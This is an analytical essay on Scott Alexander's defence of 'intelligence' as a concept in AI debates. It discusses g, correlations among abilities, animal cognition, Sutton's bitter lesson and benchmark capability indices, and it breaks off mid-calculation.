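# Scott Alexander's Defence of "Intelligence" as a Concept in Arguments About AI

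## The charge that talk of intelligence is Platonism

"We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson" is an essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It appeared on 24 July 2023 in "Machine Alignment Monday", the blog's series on artificial intelligence, and a week later as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023). Alexander defends the ordinary word "intelligence" against the complaint that it names nothing real. The complaint matters because much of the worry about AI depends on the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that their abilities grow ever faster. If there is no such thing as intelligence, it is hard to say what would increase in this process.

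Alexander was answering a tweet whose author argued that most "doomer" arguments depend on intelligence being something real, and that they become much weaker when restated in terms of separate cognitive capacities. "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In the passages that readers quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the tweet's author was explaining an "aversion to things like intelligence explosion" and raised the problem of "how any set of cognitive capabilities can be self-amplifying". Alexander blurred the author's name and added a link, telling readers he was trying to give credit without stirring up a mob.

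### Platonism, nominalism and reification

Alexander took the tweet as an accusation of Platonism. Platonists think that general terms refer to things that exist apart from any examples of them. A Platonist about circles believes that the perfect circle exists even though no plate or wheel is perfectly round. A Platonist about intelligence would believe that intelligence exists as one real thing apart from the particular abilities we observe.

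Nominalists, by contrast, think a general word is only a name for a group of particular things. For example, dandelions, nettles and bindweed belong to three different plant families, but gardeners call them all "weeds" because they are unwanted.

Reification is a mistake rather than a doctrine. People reify an abstraction or a statistical summary when they treat it as a thing with causes and effects of its own. Someone who says that bread became more expensive because of inflation comes close to this mistake, since inflation is a summary of price rises, including the rise in the price of bread.

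Hardly anyone claims to be a Platonist about intelligence, and it is not obvious that anyone needs to be one to talk about it. One reader on Astral Codex Ten asked why a nominalist could not use *g*, the general factor, which is the single number per person that best summarises the correlations between scores on different mental tests. Accepting *g* in this sense means accepting that the correlations exist, without committing to a further object behind them.

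Reification is the more serious worry, because a convinced nominalist can fall into it too. Another reader, who had agreed with the tweet and was only partly persuaded otherwise, suspected a "motte and bailey", in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then returns to a bold one. The modest claim here is that intelligence is a correlation among test scores and the like, and the bold one is that more intelligent things always conquer less intelligent ones. This reader thought that people who fear AI notice that intelligence goes along with many other qualities, include those qualities in the word's meaning, and then expect a clever machine to have all of them, including the pursuit of goals.

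That is a fair complaint against anyone who argues this way, and no definition of intelligence will prevent it. But it does less damage to the idea Alexander was defending. Someone replied in the same thread that an intelligence explosion does not require a machine with its own goals, because if an AI can raise the intelligence of AI quickly, some company will probably use it to do so and sell the result.

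### An older objection to the single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made the charge at length before the tweet, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He objected to graphs that rank minds on one line from small animals up to geniuses, as if intelligence were a single quantity like loudness. He thought minds combine many kinds of thinking in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody ranks squirrels above people. Kelly concluded that since intelligence has no single dimension, "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

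In the same year François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Venkatesh Rao went further than Kelly in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He put "general intelligence" on a list of "pseudo-traits", together with "sentience" and "consciousness", and called the whole list philosophical nonsense. He accepted that the words point to something real, but thought they do so so badly that sentences using them can read smoothly and still mean nothing.

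A later philosophy paper, *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025), describes two poles of this disagreement. Intelligence realists believe that a single computational process makes up intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many processes, each of which makes sense only in its own environment, and that comparisons across very different systems are meaningless. One of the paper's examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks matter more.

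The realist side has a formula, and it shows quite precisely where Kelly's objection bites. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ, V is how well the agent does in an environment, and w is the weight which that environment receives. Everything depends on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.2 in the forest, while a bird that steers by landmarks scores 0.5 in both. With equal weights the ant wins, 0.55 to 0.50. Give the forest three times the weight of the desert and the bird wins, 0.50 to 0.375. No fact about the two animals settles which weighting is right, and to that extent Kelly has a point.

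But suppose a third animal scores 0.95 in the desert and 0.8 in the forest. It comes out ahead under every choice of positive weights. So "smarter than" can be meaningful without a single true scale, provided that one party does better nearly everywhere. The word "nearly" allows for exceptions like the squirrel's acorns. How often one real mind does better than another nearly everywhere, and how often each is better at some things and worse at others, is an empirical question.

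Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own problem. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also note that their "realism" combines two separable claims, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Much of the dispute over Platonism comes from treating these claims as one. Alexander wants a version of the first without the metaphysics of the second. He says in his opening lines that the explosion argument only needs intelligence "to exist in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist".

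### What "general" can mean

The adjective causes as much trouble as the noun, because people use "general intelligence" for at least three different things.

Psychologists who call intelligence "general" usually mean that abilities correlate across individuals: people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. This is a fact about a population and cannot be stated about a single mind. Engineers more often mean breadth, the range of different tasks that one system can do. Correlation and breadth are independent. In a shop full of pocket calculators, for example, the models that are quicker at addition might also be quicker at division, so their abilities would correlate, but none of them could do anything except arithmetic. Sometimes "general" means the power to master any problem, which no finite system has.

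A public quarrel in December 2025 shows how easily these meanings are confused. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. He said that we feel general only because we cannot notice what we are missing. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many problems that we cannot imagine.

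Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. But he said brains are still extremely general, because an architecture like theirs could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it astonishing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all.

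Hassabis seems right that LeCun confuses breadth with unlimited ability. LeCun's argument from unimaginable problems counts only against unlimited ability, and his chess example shows only that humans are weak at one task, which is compatible with great breadth. But Hassabis changes the subject a little when he appeals to Turing machines, because that appeal concerns what a system could learn with unlimited time and memory, while breadth in the engineer's sense concerns what it can do. His remark about inventing chess is better evidence for breadth. Neither man was discussing correlations across individuals, so the exchange provides no evidence for or against *g*.

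LeCun was not making the tweet's point either, although "complete BS" sounds like it. He rejected "general" but kept "intelligence". The Decoder reports that in the same conversation he defined intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of actions and to use those predictions for planning. A strict pluralist would refuse to give a single definition like this for all cases.

The two men disagreed less about the AI systems of the time than about terminology. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 they said, in separate remarks, that current large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Part of the remaining disagreement is about where to put the threshold. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads DeepMind's Gemini models, said in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that seven years earlier he would probably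 have called today's systems artificial general intelligence. He said they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs.

### The argument of the post, and what it aims to prove

Alexander's case against the tweet has four steps.

1. Concepts in general are useful because they sum up correlations. "Strength" is his model: people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others, so the word carries information even though no single substance called strength exists.
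2. Intelligence is a concept of this kind when we apply it to people and animals.
3. It has also been a fruitful way to think about AI. Researchers who treated intelligence as something general, to be had from more computing power and data, have done better than those who tried to build in human understanding of each task. This is the "bitter lesson" of the title, a phrase from the computer scientist Richard Sutton.
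4. All this is enough to make an intelligence explosion a coherent idea.

The first step is philosophical, and one can accept it while doubting all the later ones. Steps 2 and 3 are empirical and could have turned out false. The meaning of "general" also shifts between steps 2 and 3, from correlation across individuals to breadth in one system. A reader on Astral Codex Ten raised roughly this objection, writing that replacing hand-written rules with broad training data does not show that a machine is general in the way a person is. The reader thought "non-specific" would be a safer word, since an AI could be non-specific in many ways that neither copy human abilities nor lead to an intelligence explosion. The answer in the thread was that language models now translate, write programs and interpret facts, jobs that used to need a separate system each. That establishes breadth but leaves open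 whether machines' abilities rise and fall together as people's do, and the argument also depends on some version of that claim.

Critics have sometimes taken Alexander to be claiming more than he does. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes his post as a defence of intelligence as a "coherent and somewhat monolithic concept". Alexander does use the word "coherent", but "monolithic" is a much stronger description than "a bundle of correlations", since correlations can be loose and have exceptions.

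A claim is coherent if its words mean enough for it to be true or false and it does not contradict itself. "A railway tunnel joins Dublin to Holyhead" is coherent but false, while "Seven is heavier than Tuesday" is incoherent because no measurement could bear on it. Rao considers talk of general intelligence incoherent in the same way as the second sentence, and the tweet's author leaned towards that view. Alexander aims to show that the intelligence explosion is a coherent idea that people can argue about with evidence. He concludes that his reasoning suggests only that an explosion is "coherent, not that it will actually happen".

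One reader accepted nearly all of the post but said that it established only the possibility of intelligence increasing over time, not an explosion "in the scary sense". Alexander agreed in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he was offering a possibility proof "rather than a truth proof". He said the closest he had come to a truth proof was his earlier post on the work of Tom Davidson, who had modelled how fast AI might go from automating some human work to automating all of it. Even there, he said, the reader would have to fill in some of the gaps.

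The concession is significant because the people who fear an intelligence explosion think it likely enough to act on, and showing that an explosion is possible does not show that it is likely. The reader who raised the motte and bailey predicted that the charge of Platonism would return here, because any argument that an explosion is probable would have to rely on a less well-grounded notion of intelligence than the one in the post. An argument need not do so. Davidson's model, for example, uses quantities such as computing power and the share of tasks that AI can perform, and has no separate term for intelligence. But the prediction is a good test of any such argument, and one that does rely on a less well-grounded notion has the fault described in the tweet, even if its author is not a Platonist.

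## Concepts made of correlations, in people and animals

Alexander uses physical strength as his model of a concept that sums up correlations. Strength of grip, arms and legs tends to go together, so anyone who hears that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother learns that he can probably squeeze harder, lift more and kick harder.

He had worked out this view of words five years earlier in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), which describes words as "hidden inferences" that refer to "a multidimensional correlation rather than to a single cohesive property". Without the word "stronger", we would have to compare the strength of Tyson's grip, arms, legs, torso and so on with an 80-year-old woman's. These strengths correlate so well that using one word for all of them loses little information.

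### The case against strength

An earlier LessWrong post, *There is no such thing as strength*, parodied the opposite view by urging readers to give up the word "strength". Its mock arguments were that nobody can define strength exactly, and that some people run well but lift badly. Even "arm strength" was said not to be a single ability, because a good arm-wrestler may be poor at lifting. Some readers took the post seriously, so the author added "parody" to the title and explained that people use the same arguments to deny that intelligence or race exists, and that each argument contains some truth but none is enough to establish the conclusion.

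The parody is a good reply to anyone who thinks that exceptions and vague edges are enough to abolish a concept. It cannot show that intelligence resembles strength, because that depends on how well mental abilities correlate. One reader replied that sceptics seldom want to abolish the everyday word, and only object when people treat it as a precise scientific measure. Another, who trained in strength sports, said that strength can be so specific that giant male powerlifters often do worse than tiny female weightlifters at the snatch, in which the lifter raises a barbell from the floor to overhead in one movement, because powerlifters do not practise the technique. The same reader thought "stronger" works quite well among people who are not athletes.

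Some words may be less useful than "strength" because the things they cover are not positively correlated. Alexander's 2018 essay notes that Scandinavian countries rank happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives, while Latin American countries rank happiest when surveys ask about positive emotions. He still thought "happiness" was a usable word, since everyone would call a millionaire with a loving family happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If that is right, we should expect less joy in a life rich in meaning, and a word that covers both will mislead. Whether intelligence is more like strength or happiness in this respect is a factual question.

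### What a correlation of 0.72 tells us

The post's figure for intelligence is the 0.72 correlation between maths and verbal scores on the SAT, a test that American universities use in admissions. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The figure is easier to interpret if we assume that both scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations from the average.

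We should then expect someone who is 2 standard deviations above average in maths to be 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 standard deviations above average in verbal. Individual verbal scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.72²), or about 0.69. So about 98% of such people are above average in verbal, but only about one in five is also 2 or more standard deviations above average in it.

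Now take two people at random. The chance that the one who is better at maths is also better at verbal is

1/2 + arcsin(0.72)/π ≈ 0.76

compared with 0.5 if the scores had nothing to do with each other. The chance depends heavily on the size of the gap. When two people differ by 0.2 standard deviations in maths, it is about 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. When they differ by 2 it is 93%, and when they differ by 4 it is 99.8%.

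The gap in strength between Tyson and the grandmother is very wide. Among elite athletes the gaps are very narrow, and people argue about who is stronger. *What is Strength?*, by Kind, Veit and colleagues, opens with the 2017 World's Strongest Man contest, which Eddie Hall won ahead of Hafþór Björnsson. Fans complained that the organisers had chosen events that suited Hall. In 1905, three separate World Weightlifting Championships were held, each with its own rules. Kind and colleagues nevertheless defend strength as a real general ability, and think strongman contests measure it rather well by awarding points across varied events. Alexander needs only the weaker claim that Hall and Björnsson would both beat almost anyone else at almost any of the events.

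He has also warned against reading too much into one person's score. In *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) he cited a study of 87,498 Scottish children in which IQ at age 11 correlated with adult IQ at 0.66. This is about as strong as correlations get in social science, but it explains only 44% of the variance in adult IQ (0.66 squared). Similarly, SAT maths scores explain only 52% of the variance in verbal scores.

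*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* objects that the two SAT sections are too alike to prove much, since both use language for their questions and answers. The objection has some force. In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Dalliard gives the correlations among 29 subtests of the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence test, which range from 0.046, between remembering words and a visual task, to 0.728, between two tests of mathematics. The SAT's 0.72 is almost as high as the highest of these 406 correlations, so it is an unusually strong example. But all 406 are positive, and the tasks are much more varied than the SAT's. A commenter on the LessWrong reply added that people's general scores correlate even with reaction speed and accuracy with firearms.

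### The best chess player and the highest IQ

Intellectual abilities can correlate substantially even if the best chess player on earth has only a "pretty high" IQ, probably lower than that of some professors. Alexander's post imagines someone who marvels at this and concludes that the abilities hardly correlate. Thrasymachus, a LessWrong contributor, explained the mistake in *Why the tails come apart* (2015), the essay from which Alexander took his 2018 title.

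On a scatter plot of two correlated abilities, with one dot for each person, the dots fill a slanted ellipse. The ellipse's rightmost point is not its highest point, so the person who scores highest on one ability usually doesn't score highest on the other. In Thrasymachus' baseball example, a pitch that leaves the hand fast nearly always crosses the plate fast, but the very fastest pitches out of the hand are not the very fastest at the plate.

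The effect can be large. Suppose that chess skill and IQ correlate at 0.5 (an invented figure) among a million players, and that both are normally distributed. The best player will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in chess. That player's expected IQ is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, or roughly 136 on the usual scale, and more than 7,000 of the million will have an IQ above that. So we should expect the champion to have a merely high IQ even when the correlation is fairly strong.

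### The positive manifold, and *g* without a general cause

These examples reflect a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*, in which scores on different mental tests are almost all positively correlated across people. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks it among the best-established findings in psychology and credits Charles Spearman with describing it first. But *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, notes that low, zero and negative correlations often turn up between items in intelligence tests.

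The general factor, *g*, condenses the pattern into one number per person. A simple way to compute such a number is the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that preserves as much as possible of the differences between people. Take ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.3, and scale each to a variance of 1. Since no test differs from the others, the best weights are equal, and the component holds

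(1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 37%

of the total variance. The 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and 9 × 0.3 adds its correlations with the other nine. If the tests did not correlate at all, the share would be 10%. Factor analysis, the method psychologists generally use, sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test and gives 30% in this case. For real intelligence tests, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the typical share of *g* at 40–60%.

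The statistician Cosma Shalizi was unimpressed by such percentages. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), he pointed out that whenever all the correlations are positive, there must mathematically be a general factor to which every test contributes positively, whatever produced the correlations. He generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

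Most psychologists who use *g* treat it as a cause, some general ability or property of the brain that makes people good at many tests. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in the 1910s that the correlations between tests can arise without such a cause. If the mind contained 1,000 independent elements, and each test score were the sum of 300 of them chosen at random, any two tests would share about 90 elements (30% of 300). These shared elements would account for about 90/300 of the variance in each test, so the two tests would correlate at about 0.3.

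Ten tests of this kind produce the same table of correlations as before, and the same 37%. But the ten tests probably have no element in common, since the chance that all ten use a given element is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million.

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor described 48% of the variance, compared with an average of 29% over a thousand repetitions, and the scores passed a standard check of whether a single factor is enough. Real intelligence tests fail that check, so the model fits a single factor better than real data do, and Shalizi did not offer it as a serious account of thinking. Later researchers have taken up the idea, however, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a version by Kovacs and Conway (2016) that includes both general and specialised processes. Shalizi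 says in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that correlations alone cannot show whether Thomson's model or a general cause is correct.

This is the best support for the charge of reification. Blair Fix, in *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020), calls general intelligence "a reified concept", and the charge is fair against anyone who claims, with only the correlations as evidence, that a child reads well *because of* a high *g*. If Thomson was right, *g* results from people's scores and doesn't explain them, just as the inflation rate results from individual prices and doesn't explain the price of bread.

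The bundle view survives because it doesn't depend on what causes the correlations. Someone who does well on one of Thomson's tests is still likely to do well on another, and calling them "intelligent" is still a way to convey that. In a LessWrong discussion, *g a statistical myth*, a reader noted that Shalizi and Dalliard hardly disagree on this point. Both accept that the tests correlate and give fairly consistent results, and both allow that there may be no single factor behind the correlations.

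But the bundle view is less useful to anyone who wants to increase intelligence. If there is a general cause, strengthening it will raise all ten scores, whereas strengthening one element in Thomson's model will raise about three. The correlations that justify the word "intelligence" do not show whether anything could raise intelligence as a whole.

### Intelligence from unintelligent parts

None of Thomson's elements needs to be intelligent by itself. Alexander made a similar point about machines in September 2024, in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. He listed achievements that people had once said would prove a computer intelligent, such as winning at chess, working out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to, and writing poetry. Computers had managed all of them, and each time people decided that the task had not required real intelligence. He suggested three explanations.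 Intelligence may be easy to mimic, people may be too proud ever to grant it to a machine, or "intelligence" may be a meaningless concept, because on close inspection it always turns out to be search, statistics or pattern matching. He endorsed all three but leaned towards the last, suspecting that "we've deconstructed 'intelligence' into unintelligent parts".

The word "meaningless" sounds like the tweet Alexander had argued against a year earlier, and taken literally it would contradict his argument. The remark about parts is consistent with his argument, since Tyson is strong even though no single muscle fibre can lift a suitcase.

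The bundle view also helps explain why the milestones disappointed people. They expected a machine that played excellent chess to be clever in other ways, because people who play excellent chess usually are. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the human champion in 1997, could only play chess. People had seen this correlation in humans, and it did not have to hold for machines.

### Other primates, and a list of tasks drawn up by humans

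Alexander applies the concept to animals too. He writes that "humans aren't even smarter than chimps in every way", but that they are smarter in enough ways for the comparison to make sense.

Reader and Laland collected reports of primates inventing new behaviour, using tools and learning from one another. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, primates with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. Three genera accounted for 96% of the tool use: *Pan* (chimpanzees and bonobos), *Pongo* (orangutans) and *Cebus* (capuchin monkeys). Even after a correction for how much scientists had studied each group, their rates were 2 to 5 standard deviations above the primate average. These results support calling a chimpanzee smarter than a lemur, but they don't help much in ranking the many primates that hardly use tools.

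Correlations across species could also have spurious sources, as *General Intelligence in Another Primate* cautions. That study compared individual cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, across a range of cognitive tasks and reported a general factor in their performance. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers have reported similar factors in mice, dogs and some birds, typically explaining about 40% of the variance.

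This figure is less impressive than it looks, because animal studies often use few tasks. With five tasks, an average correlation of 0.25 is enough to give a first component 40% of the variance. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, adds that the estimate changes with the choice of tasks, and that a general factor could appear simply because many tasks reward the same kind of associative learning. Studies can also understate how strongly tasks correlate. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that a weak correlation between two tasks may result from imprecise measurement.

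A more basic objection is that humans drew up the list of "intellectual" tasks and may have chosen the ones they are good at. A list drawn up by squirrels would give a lot of weight to remembering where acorns are.

*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers first gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks, to children aged two and a half and to chimpanzees and orangutans, in the largest sample of great apes that comparative psychologists had tested. The children beat both species on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones. So a list of tasks written by human scientists does not guarantee that humans will score higher, at least when the humans are toddlers. But the outcome depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since a battery of social tasks alone would have put the children well ahead.

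The way tests are selected can also make abilities look more closely related than they are. Shalizi complains that psychologists accept new intelligence tests partly because they correlate with the old ones. In one of his simulations, he dropped the worst-fitting of five random tests, and the general factor's share rose from 56% to 68%. A list of abilities that began with human school subjects could keep looking unified in this way while leaving out whatever other animals do best.

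One reply is that *g* predicts things outside the tests, including job performance, income and health, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes. But Shalizi guesses that a score combining IQ with physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life even better, and nobody would take that score for a single ability. Prediction shows that a bundle is useful, which is all Alexander claims for it, but not that the list of tasks is right.

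The primate reports answer the objection better, because wild animals invent, use tools and copy each other for their own purposes rather than to pass a test, although humans chose which behaviours to count. A list based on what matters to chimpanzees would presumably give more weight to finding fruit and judging which branches will hold. That could reverse a close result, as a different set of events might have done for Hall and Björnsson. It is much less likely to reverse the comparison between chimpanzees and adult humans, though nobody has a neutral way to sample tasks and settle how wide that gap is.

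## The bitter lesson and the abilities of AI systems

When Alexander turns from animals to machines, he relies less on test scores than on the history of AI research. He takes that history from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

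His reason is mostly that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computers they have now. If the computer stays the same, building in human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available to anyone whose method can use it.

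Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves (self-play). In speech recognition, entrants to a competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Early computer-vision methods searched images for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks use almost none of this and have only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image.

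Sutton says that human knowledge always helps in the short term and need not conflict with using more computation, although in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other. He also uses "general" to describe methods rather than systems. Each of the winning programs did a single job, and the one that beat Kasparov could not transcribe speech, so all four cases could have gone as Sutton describes even if no machine had ever had more than one ability.

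### One blob, many tasks

Alexander's post gives a broader example than Sutton's cases. Researchers once built separate systems for translating, writing programs and other tasks. Then OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, took a large "blob" of artificial neurons, arranged it well and trained it on an enormous amount of data, and the same blob learned all these tasks.

One reader objected that this step joins two claims, that intelligence is a coherent concept and that scaling up is the way to get more of it. Neither implies the other. Scaling could have worked one task at a time, producing ever larger translation programs that could only translate. Or intelligence could have been a coherent concept for machines while progress depended on careful design by hand. The success of scaling supports the concept only because a single training process improved many abilities at once,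 which anyone who expected each ability to need its own system should have found surprising.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls a 2022 debate about simple sums that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. By his account, Pinker, a psychologist who did not find intelligence a useful way to think about the problem, guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

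That is a success for the view that AI is becoming more intelligent, though a sceptic could reply that companies noticed the failures and trained their models on arithmetic. Alexander's broader claim in the letter is harder to explain away. Comparing generations from GPT-2 to GPT-6, he says that the models which translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, "often without specific attempts to train these additional skills". The argument depends on that last clause. If a company had trained each skill separately, the skills would have improved together simply because the company was working on all of them.

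Sutton doubts that language models follow his lesson. In a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in *The Bitter Lesson and the Old Philosophers* (2025), he argued that systems that learn from experience will eventually outperform those that learn by imitation. A language model first learns to predict what people have written, so it relies heavily on human knowledge as well as computation. Sutton's doubt is consistent with his 2019 essay, which called for machines that can discover things as we can, "not which contain what we have discovered".

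If Sutton is right, Alexander's main example only partly fits the lesson in his title. But Alexander's argument requires only that one training process produce many abilities, and it matters little whether the knowledge came from people. Sutton's doubt does suggest a less exciting explanation for the breadth of these abilities, that language models can do many things because people have written about many things.

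AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as bigger computers, although a popular summary of the bitter lesson mentions only the computers. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. This is compatible with what Sutton wrote. He praised methods that make good use of computation, and a better learning algorithm is such a method as long as it doesn't have knowledge of particular tasks built into it. Because algorithms matter too, nobody can infer a model's abilities just from the amount of computation used to train it.

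### The football quotient

The LessWrong reply *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* accepts that IQ is useful for people but denies that it carries over to machines. It proposes a "football quotient", or FQ, which adds up a player's scores for dribbling, shooting and other skills. The FQ would explain much of the variation between players and might even work passably for basketball, though it would miss some things about goalkeepers, and two players with the same FQ might play very differently.

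Suppose the FQ test has a written half and a physical half. American adults' scores on the two halves would probably correlate, since people who play football learn the rules. GPT-4, the leading model when the reply appeared in 2023, might have reached the 99th percentile on the written half, but it could not have taken the physical half. A trained monkey might have managed some of the physical half but none of the written half.

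The reply attributes the difference to architecture. Nearly all people have working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their bodies, so a test only has to measure how well these work. An AI system may lack any of them. GPT-4 might pass the bar exam but could not represent a client over several meetings, because it had no lasting memory. Voyager, a program that used a language model to play the video game Minecraft, could mine diamonds but could not build a house, because its vision was too poor. On this view, it makes sense to call GPT-4 smarter than GPT-2, but not to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

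Most of these examples are now out of date. Leading models take in images as well as text, use other software, keep notes from one session to the next and work through long tasks as agents. The physical half of the football test has held up best, since controlling a body is still among the least reliable abilities of general-purpose models. A commenter on the reply had expected something like this. They thought that separating AI into distinct functions was sensible around 2018 but was becoming less so, because the impressive advances had come from larger models and more data rather than from adding one domain after another. They even expected that models which handle images could soon program football-playing robots.

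The same commenter agreed that AI systems have no *g*, with the large exception that the raw amount of computation might play a similar role. People's general scores may correlate so widely because a brain uses much the same design of neuron throughout, and that design varies from person to person. Better neurons would then help with everything, much as more computation or more efficient software would in machines.

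Kaplan's remark about algorithms counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which computation alone corresponds to *g*, because two models trained with equal computation can differ greatly if one has the better algorithm. The commenter allows for this by also mentioning the efficiency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The leading language models are now nearly all transformers, a single family of neural networks, and they learn from similar text. If a shared architecture is what gives people a common factor, these models should have one too. The self-driving car is still a good example of a system outside this family.

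### One number for many benchmarks

Researchers compare language models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, about the vertical axis in graphs of AI progress, reports that benchmark scores form a positive manifold, as people's scores on mental tests do.

The research group Epoch AI condenses these scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues (2025). The index assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

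score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* point out that not every model has to take every benchmark, because benchmarks that several models share link the rest together.

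The formula gives each model one capability number because its designers built it to, so the number's existence is no evidence that machine intelligence is one thing. Shalizi could likewise extract a general factor from random positive correlations. The evidence is the correlations that the formula describes and how closely it fits them.

The Forum essay is sceptical about the size of the gaps between models, because it depends on the curve σ and other curves would fit about as well. The order of the models is much more reliable, and the index correlates at about 0.97 with their plain ranks. Alexander's claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 depends only on the order, but a claim that progress is speeding up also depends on the size of the gaps.

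Choosing benchmarks raises the same difficulty as listing the tasks on which humans beat chimpanzees. Designers want benchmarks that distinguish between current models, so they have little use for a task that every model passes or every model fails. Alexander warns that an apparent change in the pace of AI progress may come from a change in the benchmarks.

Time is a more serious complication. If children between 4 and 14 take a vocabulary test and a long-jump test, their scores will correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Comparing AI models from several years is like comparing children of different ages.

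Suppose, with invented numbers, that models take ten benchmarks and that general progress from year to year contributes a variance of 3 to each score. Differences between models of the same year contribute a variance of 1 and have nothing to do with each other across benchmarks. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and the first principal component holds

(1 + 9 × 0.75)/10 = 78%

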